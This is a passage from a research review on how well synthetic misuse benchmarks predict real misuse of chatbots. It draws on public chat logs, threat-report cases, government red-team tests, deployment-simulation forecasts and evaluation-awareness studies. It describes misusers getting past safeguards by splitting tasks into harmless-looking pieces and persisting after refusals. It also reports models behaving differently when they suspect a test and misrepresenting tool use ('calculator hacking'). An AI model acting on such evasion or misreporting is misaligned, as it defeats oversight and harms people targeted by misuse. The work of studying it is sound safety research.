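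| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | Models | 142.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, all prompts | Users | 69.5 |
| WildChat, all prompts | Users | 295.6 |

The figures for the logs cover harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and the teams may have counted tokens differently. WildChat's standard deviation is also more than five times its mean, so a small number of very long messages raise its average. The table therefore can't show how long a real harmful request usually is, but it does show that a short prompt is not a sign that a model wrote it. The model-written prompts in WildJailbreak are about eight times as long as the human-written ones in HarmBench, because the developers had models apply tactics from real chat logs. At the other extreme, the prompts in KZ-SafetyPrompts average six words, although its developers say they resemble typical user queries.

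Most benchmarks test a single exchange, as Yu and colleagues found, but about 41% of the real conversations in WildChat have more than one turn (a user's message and the reply), and 3.7% have more than ten. The logs offer some support for testing single exchanges, since OpenAI's tool flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones, according to Zeng, Hasan and He. But their figures imply that about 43% of flagged messages came later in a conversation, where the model's answer could depend on the earlier exchanges.

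There is less evidence on spelling and clarity. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of WildChat prompts and noted that users often don't say what they want, change the subject halfway through or switch between languages. Some of their examples contain spelling mistakes. They didn't count any of these features or look at harmful prompts separately. Benchmark prompts are probably tidier than real harmful prompts, but these papers don't measure the difference.

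### Whether real misusers avoid open language

Many people in the logs state their intentions openly, which Golchin and Wetter claim even minimally capable attackers rarely do. The template that asks for something toxic uses the word "toxic". Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven well-known jailbreak prompts that circulate online and found 9,845 uses of them. The most common appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users, and openly demands explicit sexual material. People who paste in such a prompt are trying to get around the chatbot's rules, but they aren't hiding what they want.

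Lin and colleagues also warn that seemingly friendly questions can hide harm. In their test data, OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreaking ones. Zeng, Hasan and He likewise found that jailbreak attempts often contain no toxic wording for such a tool to detect.

The low detection rate reflects the weakness of OpenAI's tool, though, as well as users disguising their requests. The tool did almost as badly on toxic messages in general as on jailbreaks, and several of the missed messages that Zheng and colleagues print are blunt requests for violent, sexual or racist text.

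The evidence fits a weaker claim than Golchin and Wetter's, which is that many ordinary users of free chatbots ask openly for forbidden material and some use tricks. None of these studies counted how many do each. In ToxicChat, about a quarter of the toxic messages were jailbreaks, but the rest could have been disguised in other ways. Prompts flagged by software can't show how common open requests are, because the software selects for open language. Human readers could rate the roughly 720 toxic messages in ToxicChat for how openly they state their purpose. That would give an estimate for one chatbot in the spring of 2023, but little evidence about skilled attackers.

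How openly users show their intent probably also depends on the type of harm. Someone trying to break into an account can pose as its owner, but a user who wants an erotic story has to ask for one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* calls prompts with unclear intent "dual-use" and finds that most of them concern unlawful activity, which the moderation tool behind the public logs didn't cover. The logs may therefore overstate how open misusers are.

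### Why the logs are not a gold standard

Recorded prompts can be artificial too. A hobbyist may ask Vicuna for bomb-making instructions only to see whether it refuses, with no more use for the answer than a researcher who writes the same request for a benchmark. For this reason, Zeng, Hasan and He describe the LMSYS conversations as evaluation traffic and warn against applying their rates to deployed assistants. Comparing benchmark prompts with such a log partly means comparing formal tests with informal ones.

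Different chatbots also attract different users. In the same audit, the share of opening messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% depending on the model. Users wrote these messages before the model replied, so its behaviour in the conversation can't explain the difference. Repeated messages inflated the range, but after the researchers removed duplicates, the highest rate was still about 15 times the lowest. Models with little safety training seem to attract people who want content that other models refuse to produce. A log from one product may therefore be a poor guide to misuse of another, even if every prompt in it is sincere.

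Free, anonymous access probably increases the share of some kinds of misuse, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may have drawn more toxic content to WildChat. Other kinds are likely to be missing. Fraudsters have good reason to avoid a site where they are told their conversations will be published, and organised misuse hardly appears in these logs. Removing personal data creates another gap, because a request to harass a particular person is likely to contain that person's name, and Zheng and colleagues tried to delete entire conversations with such details. WildChat could therefore help predict some failures in deployment but reveal little about the most serious misusers.

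The logs are also old. People wrote most of these prompts for Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and other early models, before chatbots routinely browsed the web or carried out tasks in users' accounts. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that the newer part contains huge spikes in daily activity that did not look like conversation, and its analysis uses only the data from before September 2024.

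Automatic flagging makes it hard to extract a good sample of harmful prompts, even from the older data. In WildChat, at least one of the two tools flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them toxic. Requiring two tools to agree, as Li and colleagues did with LMSYS-Chat-1M, would have discarded nearly two-thirds of the flagged messages in WildChat, most of them apparently harmful. Neither figure includes harmful requests that both tools missed.

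## What documented cases of misuse look like

Organised misusers hardly appear in the public chat logs, but they are the main subject of AI companies' threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). OpenAI and Google publish similar reports.

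Reports like Anthropic's are good evidence of how determined misusers work, but not of how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic describes nine influence operations and six weapons cases. It chose them because they were notable or new, and warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". A benchmark with the same proportions would reflect the company's choice of cases.

Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Even this larger count can't be used to weight a benchmark, because it includes only people Anthropic caught and counts accounts, each of which may have sent a handful of requests or thousands.

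### What the records miss

A company sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic can often see people planning an influence operation, but not what happens to the material once it leaves Claude. Some people who misuse models also spread their work over several services. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in one campaign in February 2026, so probably none of the companies involved had the whole record.

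Other people who misuse models avoid the large companies. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NCITE, a US terrorism research centre, found that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safety guardrails. Their requests to these models would not appear in any threat report by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also misses some misuse of Claude, or finds it late. It began investigating one Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an outside group.

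Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, rely mainly on press reports, so their cases differ from those in other sources. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024) presents a taxonomy based on about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Faking a person's likeness and falsifying evidence were among the most common tactics, and most cases took little technical skill. Many involved images, audio or video, which a benchmark of text prompts leaves out.

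The press also favours violence and well-known victims. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* lists violence linked to chatbots, including the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and injured at least 25. Brief reports like these establish that a harm occurred but give little detail about how the attacker worded the requests.

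### Four cases from Anthropic's report

Anthropic describes one person in rural Bangladesh who produced fabricated news in favour of the Awami League, a party then out of power. This person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote a program that requested Bengali news copy in a set format. Each batch consisted of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Videos that matched the output appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

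In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The attacker worked alone for a month, using only access keys stolen from Anthropic customers, and had a group of AI agents look for weaknesses, review code and check findings. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, as well as student applications, some from minors. The attacker then had Claude help build a search engine for people connected with a political movement, and published it on the dark web. Someone who saw only the requests to build the search engine, without the stolen data, might have taken them for ordinary software engineering.

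In the third case, a cell in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers. The cell ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and another to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the aim. It test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

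An actor in Iran built malware and fake login pages to use against other Iranians. The actor used Claude through free accounts under 16 single-user organisations, mostly for web-development requests that looked harmless individually. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller pieces. According to Anthropic, the actor used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live attacks, so the harm to victims is unknown.

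Anthropic gives no session counts for these four cases, but it describes instruction files that people reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions in its overview of influence operations. It concludes that such operations increasingly do not rely on individual prompts.

Some people in the report were open about their purpose. Three Iranian propagandists masked their location to get access to Claude, then repeatedly told it their location, institution and job. A contractor who monitored dissidents, probably for the Chinese state, told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. Someone whose employer treats surveillance as routine office work has little reason to disguise it. These cases count against Golchin and Wetter's claim that even minimally capable adversaries rarely use overt language. But people who state their purpose are easier to catch, so the report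 may overrepresent them.

### One case beside a one-line prompt

The Iranian phishing case is the easiest to compare with a benchmark because it involves a harm that many benchmarks include. A typical prompt on this subject might be "Write a fake login page that steals passwords." (This is an invented example.)

| | One-line prompt | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | None | Work continued across later, smaller sessions |
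| Division of the task | The whole aim in one sentence | Many pieces, most of them harmless in isolation |
| Tools | None | Finished code that relied on a messaging app, cloud storage and other outside services |
| Stated purpose | Openly criminal | Usually ordinary web development |
| Persistence | One attempt | Repeated attempts from accounts under 16 organisations |
| Actor's own skill | Plays no part | Needed to plan the pieces, fit them together and test them |

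The one-line prompt closely resembles the requests that Claude mostly refused. A benchmark made of such prompts might fairly estimate how Claude treats openly malicious requests, which this actor did send, but it would be little help in estimating how Claude treats the rest of the actor's work.

Adding the separate pieces to a benchmark wouldn't solve the problem either. A judge model that reads one answer at a time would correctly mark most of them as harmless, because honest developers also ask for login pages. A target model that refused all such requests would be useless for web development. The harm comes from combining the pieces, so the tester would have to score the whole project, and in practice the model's developer may have to catch the misuse by monitoring accounts.

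None of the six differences depends on whether a language model wrote the prompt. A researcher who types a one-line request by hand leaves out the same things, and a developer could tell a language model to write a series of prompts for a long project.

Some serious cases do involve short requests, though. A student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a report on people whom the authorities wanted to stop from protesting or filing complaints. Claude refused at first, but the student tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target, sorted by the kind of control to apply to each. Anthropic describes this as the work of a single prompt. A one-line benchmark prompt about political repression would resemble this case fairly well, but would lack the second attempt and the names.

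### The GAO's covert tests

A small experiment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives some idea of how much persistence matters. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tried to obtain attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to the office's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November. ABC News reports that they tested each platform once, randomly assigning it one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid.

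*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a blog post by Brinsa (2026), gives the fullest account of the procedure outside the report. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a nonprofit research organisation and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. When the investigators continued the conversations, all four platforms eventually produced information that GAO judged usable for an attack. This took under 12 hours on each platform, less than half of the 24 working hours GAO had allowed.

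GAO found that the plans included specific targets, timing and methods. In every test, the platform's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. Brinsa adds that one company suspended the investigators' account only after the test ended.

A benchmark made up of the prewritten prompts would have given all four platforms a failure rate of 0%. According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. If every response had an independent 0.9% chance of failing, a user who received 325 of them would have a 95% chance of getting at least one failure. A comparison between the GAO tests and a benchmark score has to account for the number of attempts, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue for attacks in general.

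Four tests are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they are treated as independent samples of the same thing, four successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, the rate at which four in a row would happen 5% of the time. GAO did not publish which company's product gave which result, so readers can't use the tests to rank the four companies. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

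GAO's checks on the plans were unusually thorough. Investigators visited suggested locations, looked into whether they could buy the materials, and consulted experts, including the commander of a bomb squad. They did not build anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would succeed. It acknowledges that the information was not new, but sees a danger in the platforms' speed, because they assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. Tests of chatbots alone can't establish that they save this much time, because that requires a comparison with people who worked without them.

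The investigators had no use for the plans, so their requests were artificial in the same sense as a benchmark's. But the investigators could respond to what the chatbot wrote, so they exposed failures that the prewritten prompts had missed. This suggests that whether a test can adapt can matter more than whether it is artificial. However, the investigators were paid to keep going, and a real amateur might have given up after the first refusals.

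### How the cases compare with benchmark categories

A broad benchmark such as AIR-Bench probably has a category for nearly every harm in Anthropic's report. Cybercrime, fraud and biological weapons are standard categories. The main exception is distillation, which mostly harms the company whose model is copied. The benchmark and the report differ more in the specific requests within each category.

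| Area | Typical benchmark request | Requests in the documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A piece of malware, or instructions for an attack | Teams of agents that look for weaknesses, break in and sort stolen data |
| Influence operations | A false article or post | Articles in bulk, software for running fake accounts, planning manuals |
| Surveillance | Private information about one person | Databases, dashboards and daily reports on many people |
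| Conventional weapons | Instructions for making a bomb or gun | Guidance and targeting software, emails to suppliers |

People in the documented cases mostly wanted the model to do work for them, while many benchmark prompts ask for information. The hacktivist and the Yemeni cell needed software written and debugged, and the figure for offensive tooling suggests that the people behind most of the 832 banned accounts did too. RAG-Safety-Bench is an extreme example of a benchmark that asks for information, since all of its questions have answers in Wikipedia.

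A person or a language model writing prompts from a list of harms would miss some of the requests. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic ran a radio station, and its manager had Claude write job descriptions, a disciplinary procedure and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote the criteria the operators used to score the staff's articles, and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. A benchmark category for political disinformation would probably contain requests for false stories but none about managing staff.

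The surveillance cases suggest that this gap can affect a benchmark's result. Two units linked to Iran's security forces used Claude to build tools for identifying and profiling Iranians. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for software. In Mali, a consultant used Claude for most of the engineering on a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. A benchmark that tested surveillance only through requests for a named person's private details could show a low failure rate and miss both cases.

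Benchmarks also commonly include hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, which match none of the seven areas in Anthropic's threat report. In the public chat logs, by contrast, most of the flagged material is sexual. The logs and the report differ because they cover different people. Free chatbots attract many individuals who want forbidden text for themselves, while a threat intelligence team looks for organised groups and serious attackers. A developer who wanted a benchmark to match "real misuse" would have to choose which of these populations to represent, or combine them with weights that nobody has measured.

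Explosives look overrepresented too. They make up 31% of RAG-Safety-Bench, but Anthropic's weapons cases mainly concern software and procurement. Still, this is weak evidence that few people ask chatbots about bombs. Individuals who ask and get a refusal are unlikely to appear in a report on notable operations, even if there are many of them.

A benchmark that only copied documented misuse would also miss some threats. For the rarest and gravest harms, such as a deliberately caused pandemic, there may be no completed case to copy, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the test, so a person or a language model has to invent those prompts. Documented cases also become outdated quickly. Anthropic first described largely autonomous cyberattacks in November 2025, in a campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every type of attacker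 it had investigated, including people acting alone.

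## Whether test results predict failures in deployed systems

To check whether a benchmark's scores predict failures after release, researchers need failure rates from a deployed system, which usually only the developer has. OpenAI published a large check of this kind, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in June 2026. Its researchers forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, using either a random sample of users' conversations or prompts chosen for difficulty. Both sets came from real users, so the study is only indirect evidence about prompts written by a model.

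### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls the method based on random conversations *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
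4. Have a judge model grade every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The method uses prompts from real traffic, so its results don't need to be reweighted to correct for an artificial mix of prompts. But it assumes that people will ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one.

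The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast misbehaviour in 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern misalignment, such as lying about tool use. They fixed these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

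The comparison set was Challenging Prompts, a set of tests from OpenAI's system cards consisting of real user prompts that had already led a model to misbehave.

The forecast rates are shares of all replies, while a benchmark's failure rate covers only replies to harmful requests. The two are related like this:

rate in traffic = share of messages that are harmful requests × failure rate on those requests

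A rate of 16 per 100,000 could mean that few people ask or that the model nearly always refuses, and the study doesn't separate the two.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

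Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. All four models scored 0.0% unsafe on those prompts, so the test could not detect any change, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Saturation therefore explains part of the gap between the two methods. The real extremism rates were between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, so some of those changes may reflect just a few replies.

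For GPT-5.4, the researchers also used the Challenging Prompts scores to forecast the real rate. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the nine categories that both methods cover.

| Harmful content | Previous model's real rate | Forecast from simulation | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
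| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

Simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine. The researchers don't treat this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the results.

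The conversion also puts Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage. For each category, the researchers fitted a line to the test scores and real rates of three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

Three points are very few for estimating the fitted line's two parameters. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the forecast from the line was 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was about 16 times as high, so the perfect score didn't mean that the problem had gone away.

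Simulation did not beat a forecast that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. Eleven categories had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and simulation came closer in 8 of them. That second comparison favors simulation, because it selects categories where a forecast of no change is certain to be well off, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

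The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A forecast that reused the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They removed this source of error by comparing simulations of GPT-5.4 on old and new conversations, and the largest gap was then about 2.5-fold. The mix of conversations apparently changed only modestly, at least over a few months.

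Errors that large were rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. The forecasts also correlate strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast that separated the common categories from the rare ones would correlate well.

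The failure rate in deployment also changes over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may have contributed. A benchmark run once before release can't predict this weekly variation.

### What the comparison implies for synthetic prompts

Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts selected for difficulty, predicted changes poorly. This is evidence against selecting prompts for difficulty, but not direct evidence against having a model write them. The researchers call the set a strong stand-in for traditional tests because one might expect real prompts to predict at least as well as handwritten or synthetic ones. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A synthetic set not filtered for difficulty might predict changes better than Challenging Prompts did.

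A simulation can reveal new problems that a list of prompts would probably miss. Calculator hacking, in which a model misuses its browser to do sums, first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a simulation would have revealed it before release. A developer who starts from a list of known harms is unlikely to think of this behavior, whether a person or a model writes the prompts.

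Deployment simulation can also miss misuse. The ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who don't share their data for model improvement, and everyone who uses OpenAI's API. Careful misusers may well be more common in some of these groups. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

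More fundamentally, the judge grades one reply at a time, both before and after release, so it would probably miss harmful work split into harmless-looking pieces, as in the Iranian phishing case. The forecast and the measured rate could therefore match exactly while both omit this kind of misuse.

### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study from OpenAI, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could replace that traffic. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and graded the replies in 19 categories. They compared the results with rates from each model's deployment.

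Forecasts based on WildChat were rough but useful, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main paper's comparison, which covers three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

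This is better than one might expect from conversations two to three years older than the traffic they were meant to predict. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. WildChat's users were also far from typical. Apparently, real prompts can provide some information about current use without matching it closely.

The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to *agentic* use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. The six are failures such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done, and none is a kind of misuse. But many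 of the documented misusers relied on agents and coding tools, so old chat logs are probably a poor guide to their requests too.

An outside tester might also get worse results than Sheahan and Carroll, who ran the models with the released product's safety systems and could show the judge the models' private reasoning. Without the reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. They didn't report results without the safety systems, and losing those could matter more for harmful content.

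### A synthetic audit with nearly the same ranking

The most direct evidence in favour of synthetic tests comes from the same study and involves Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. In a Petri audit, one model (the auditor) follows a short instruction describing a scenario. It plays the user and invents the system prompt and any tool outputs. The target model responds over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. Models write the whole conversation, but people have written and revised many of the scenario instructions.

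Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They used GPT-5.4 to flag replies containing anything misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged. Eleven of these models also appeared in a plot of Petri scores that Jan Leike of Anthropic had published. For those 11 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

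Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how models act in the high-stakes situations Petri is designed to create. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making up facts or complying too readily, and reveal less about high-stakes behaviour than its designers intended. In that case, both tests would measure something like general quality.

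The second explanation for the close match seems more likely. Models improve over time on both sets of scores, so a list sorted by release date might agree fairly well with either. An OpenAI model was also judging other OpenAI models. An older judge produced almost the same order, but it was also from OpenAI, so the comparison didn't test whether the company's judges favour its own models. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri plot from release dates.

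This agreement is between two tests, and Sheahan and Carroll could compare WildChat with real deployments only for OpenAI's models, where the match was looser. When they ranked five models within each category, the average correlation between the WildChat ranking and the ranking from real deployments was 0.57. A synthetic test could therefore agree with WildChat and still put two similar models in the wrong order. The overall scores also combine many kinds of behaviour, so the result doesn't show that synthetic requests for harmful help rank models in the same order as requests from real misusers would.

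Even a good ranking wouldn't make Petri's scores usable as failure rates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which introduces a version with 181 scenarios, warns that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary".

### Whether models recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI's simulation study measured it by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own behaviour and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% from deployment simulation.

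These traditional tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, programming, mathematics and technical questions. None of them was a benchmark of harmful requests, so the figures can't be applied directly to AdvBench or HarmBench. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on safety tests more generally. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from real ones, and the classifiers correctly identified existing safety evaluations as tests.

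Models can recognise tests even when people wrote them. GPT-5.2 recognised as tests 99.9% of the transcripts from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and every transcript from SWE-Bench, which uses real software problems from GitHub. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests because users were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

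A model may also recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming transcripts and 0.018% of real traffic, but never in the programming, mathematics and question-answering tests. The 26.8% is not typical of the scheming tests, because one sabotage test with a rate of 43.7% supplied more than half of the transcripts, while eight of the 15 tests had a rate of zero.

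### How evaluation awareness affects refusals

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) had an open model, Qwen3-32B, answer 55 harmful prompts from FORTRESS 500 times each. They used another model to check whether the reasoning behind each answer showed suspicion of a test, and if so, what kind.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
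| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both kinds of test | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

(The remaining answers were too short to grade.)

Qwen refused more than twice as often in answers that expressed suspicion of a safety test as in answers that mentioned no test. Its overall refusal rate was 44.7%, ten percentage points higher than in answers that mentioned no test. If suspicion caused the whole ten-point difference, the benchmark would considerably overstate how safe Qwen is with users who don't arouse suspicion.

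That is probably an overestimate. A blatantly harmful prompt may make a model both suspect a test and refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri also picked the 55 prompts that produced the most suspicion, so the effect across all of FORTRESS should be smaller.

To test for a causal effect, they took answers that mentioned no test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning and let Qwen continue from there. In their main comparison, the refusal rate differed by 21.9 percentage points between a sentence about testing whether Qwen would refuse and one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. The paper's results section is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, but according to its discussion section, the sentences about abilities led to fewer refusals. A model's reasoning about the purpose of a test can therefore change its answer, though the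 effect may be much smaller in other models.

People wrote the original FORTRESS prompts. Synthetic prompts might arouse more or less suspicion, but none of these studies compared human-written and synthetic versions of the same harmful requests.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments that changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. More awareness made them carry out harmful tasks more often, while less awareness had different effects in different models. OpenAI's work on how models reason about oversight suggests one reason. A model can correctly spot a test but misjudge what the tester wants, so it may conclude that the test rewards following instructions, and comply.

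### What happens when synthetic audits become more realistic

If synthetic tests give distorted results because they are artificial, making them more realistic should change the results. Several teams have tried this with Petri. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting, and edited the scenario instructions by hand. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested by a median of 47.3%, but most models misbehaved about as often as before.

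Anthropic distinguishes clues that a model is being tested that come from careless construction, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results, from clues that are part of the scenario. Testers can remove the careless ones, but clues in the scenario are harder to avoid in a misuse benchmark because the harmful request itself may make a model suspicious.

Testers can also show a model an audit and a real conversation and ask which looks more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the audit, and about 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. In a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, giving auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for cheating on tasks, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

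In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions short and had an auditor continue them. These audits had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits invented from scratch. The comparison includes only ten original sessions and concerns coding agents that exceed their instructions, not misuse. Still, the models wrote everything after the cut, so machine authorship doesn't by itself make a conversation look artificial.

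*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that realism can affect a comparison between models. For each step of an audit, the auditor drafted several versions, revised them using the target model's criticism and kept the one the target judged most realistic. The realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Concerning behaviour became more common in Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less common in GPT-5.5.

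Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the revised audits were less overt and more gradual for every model, so the results differed because the models responded differently. The harm was often explicit in the original audits, and Sonnet refused. When the revised audits placed the same harm inside routine work, Sonnet often complied, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 had been the most willing to comply with blunt harmful requests, and the subtler requests did not have the same effect on it as on Sonnet.

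Some of the revised audits drifted from their original purpose, especially those for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's decline also appeared in the audits that stayed on topic. A benchmark of blunt requests could therefore make GPT-5.5 look worse compared with Sonnet than it would when a misuser hides the harm in ordinary work.

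## Ways to check synthetic prompts and supplement them

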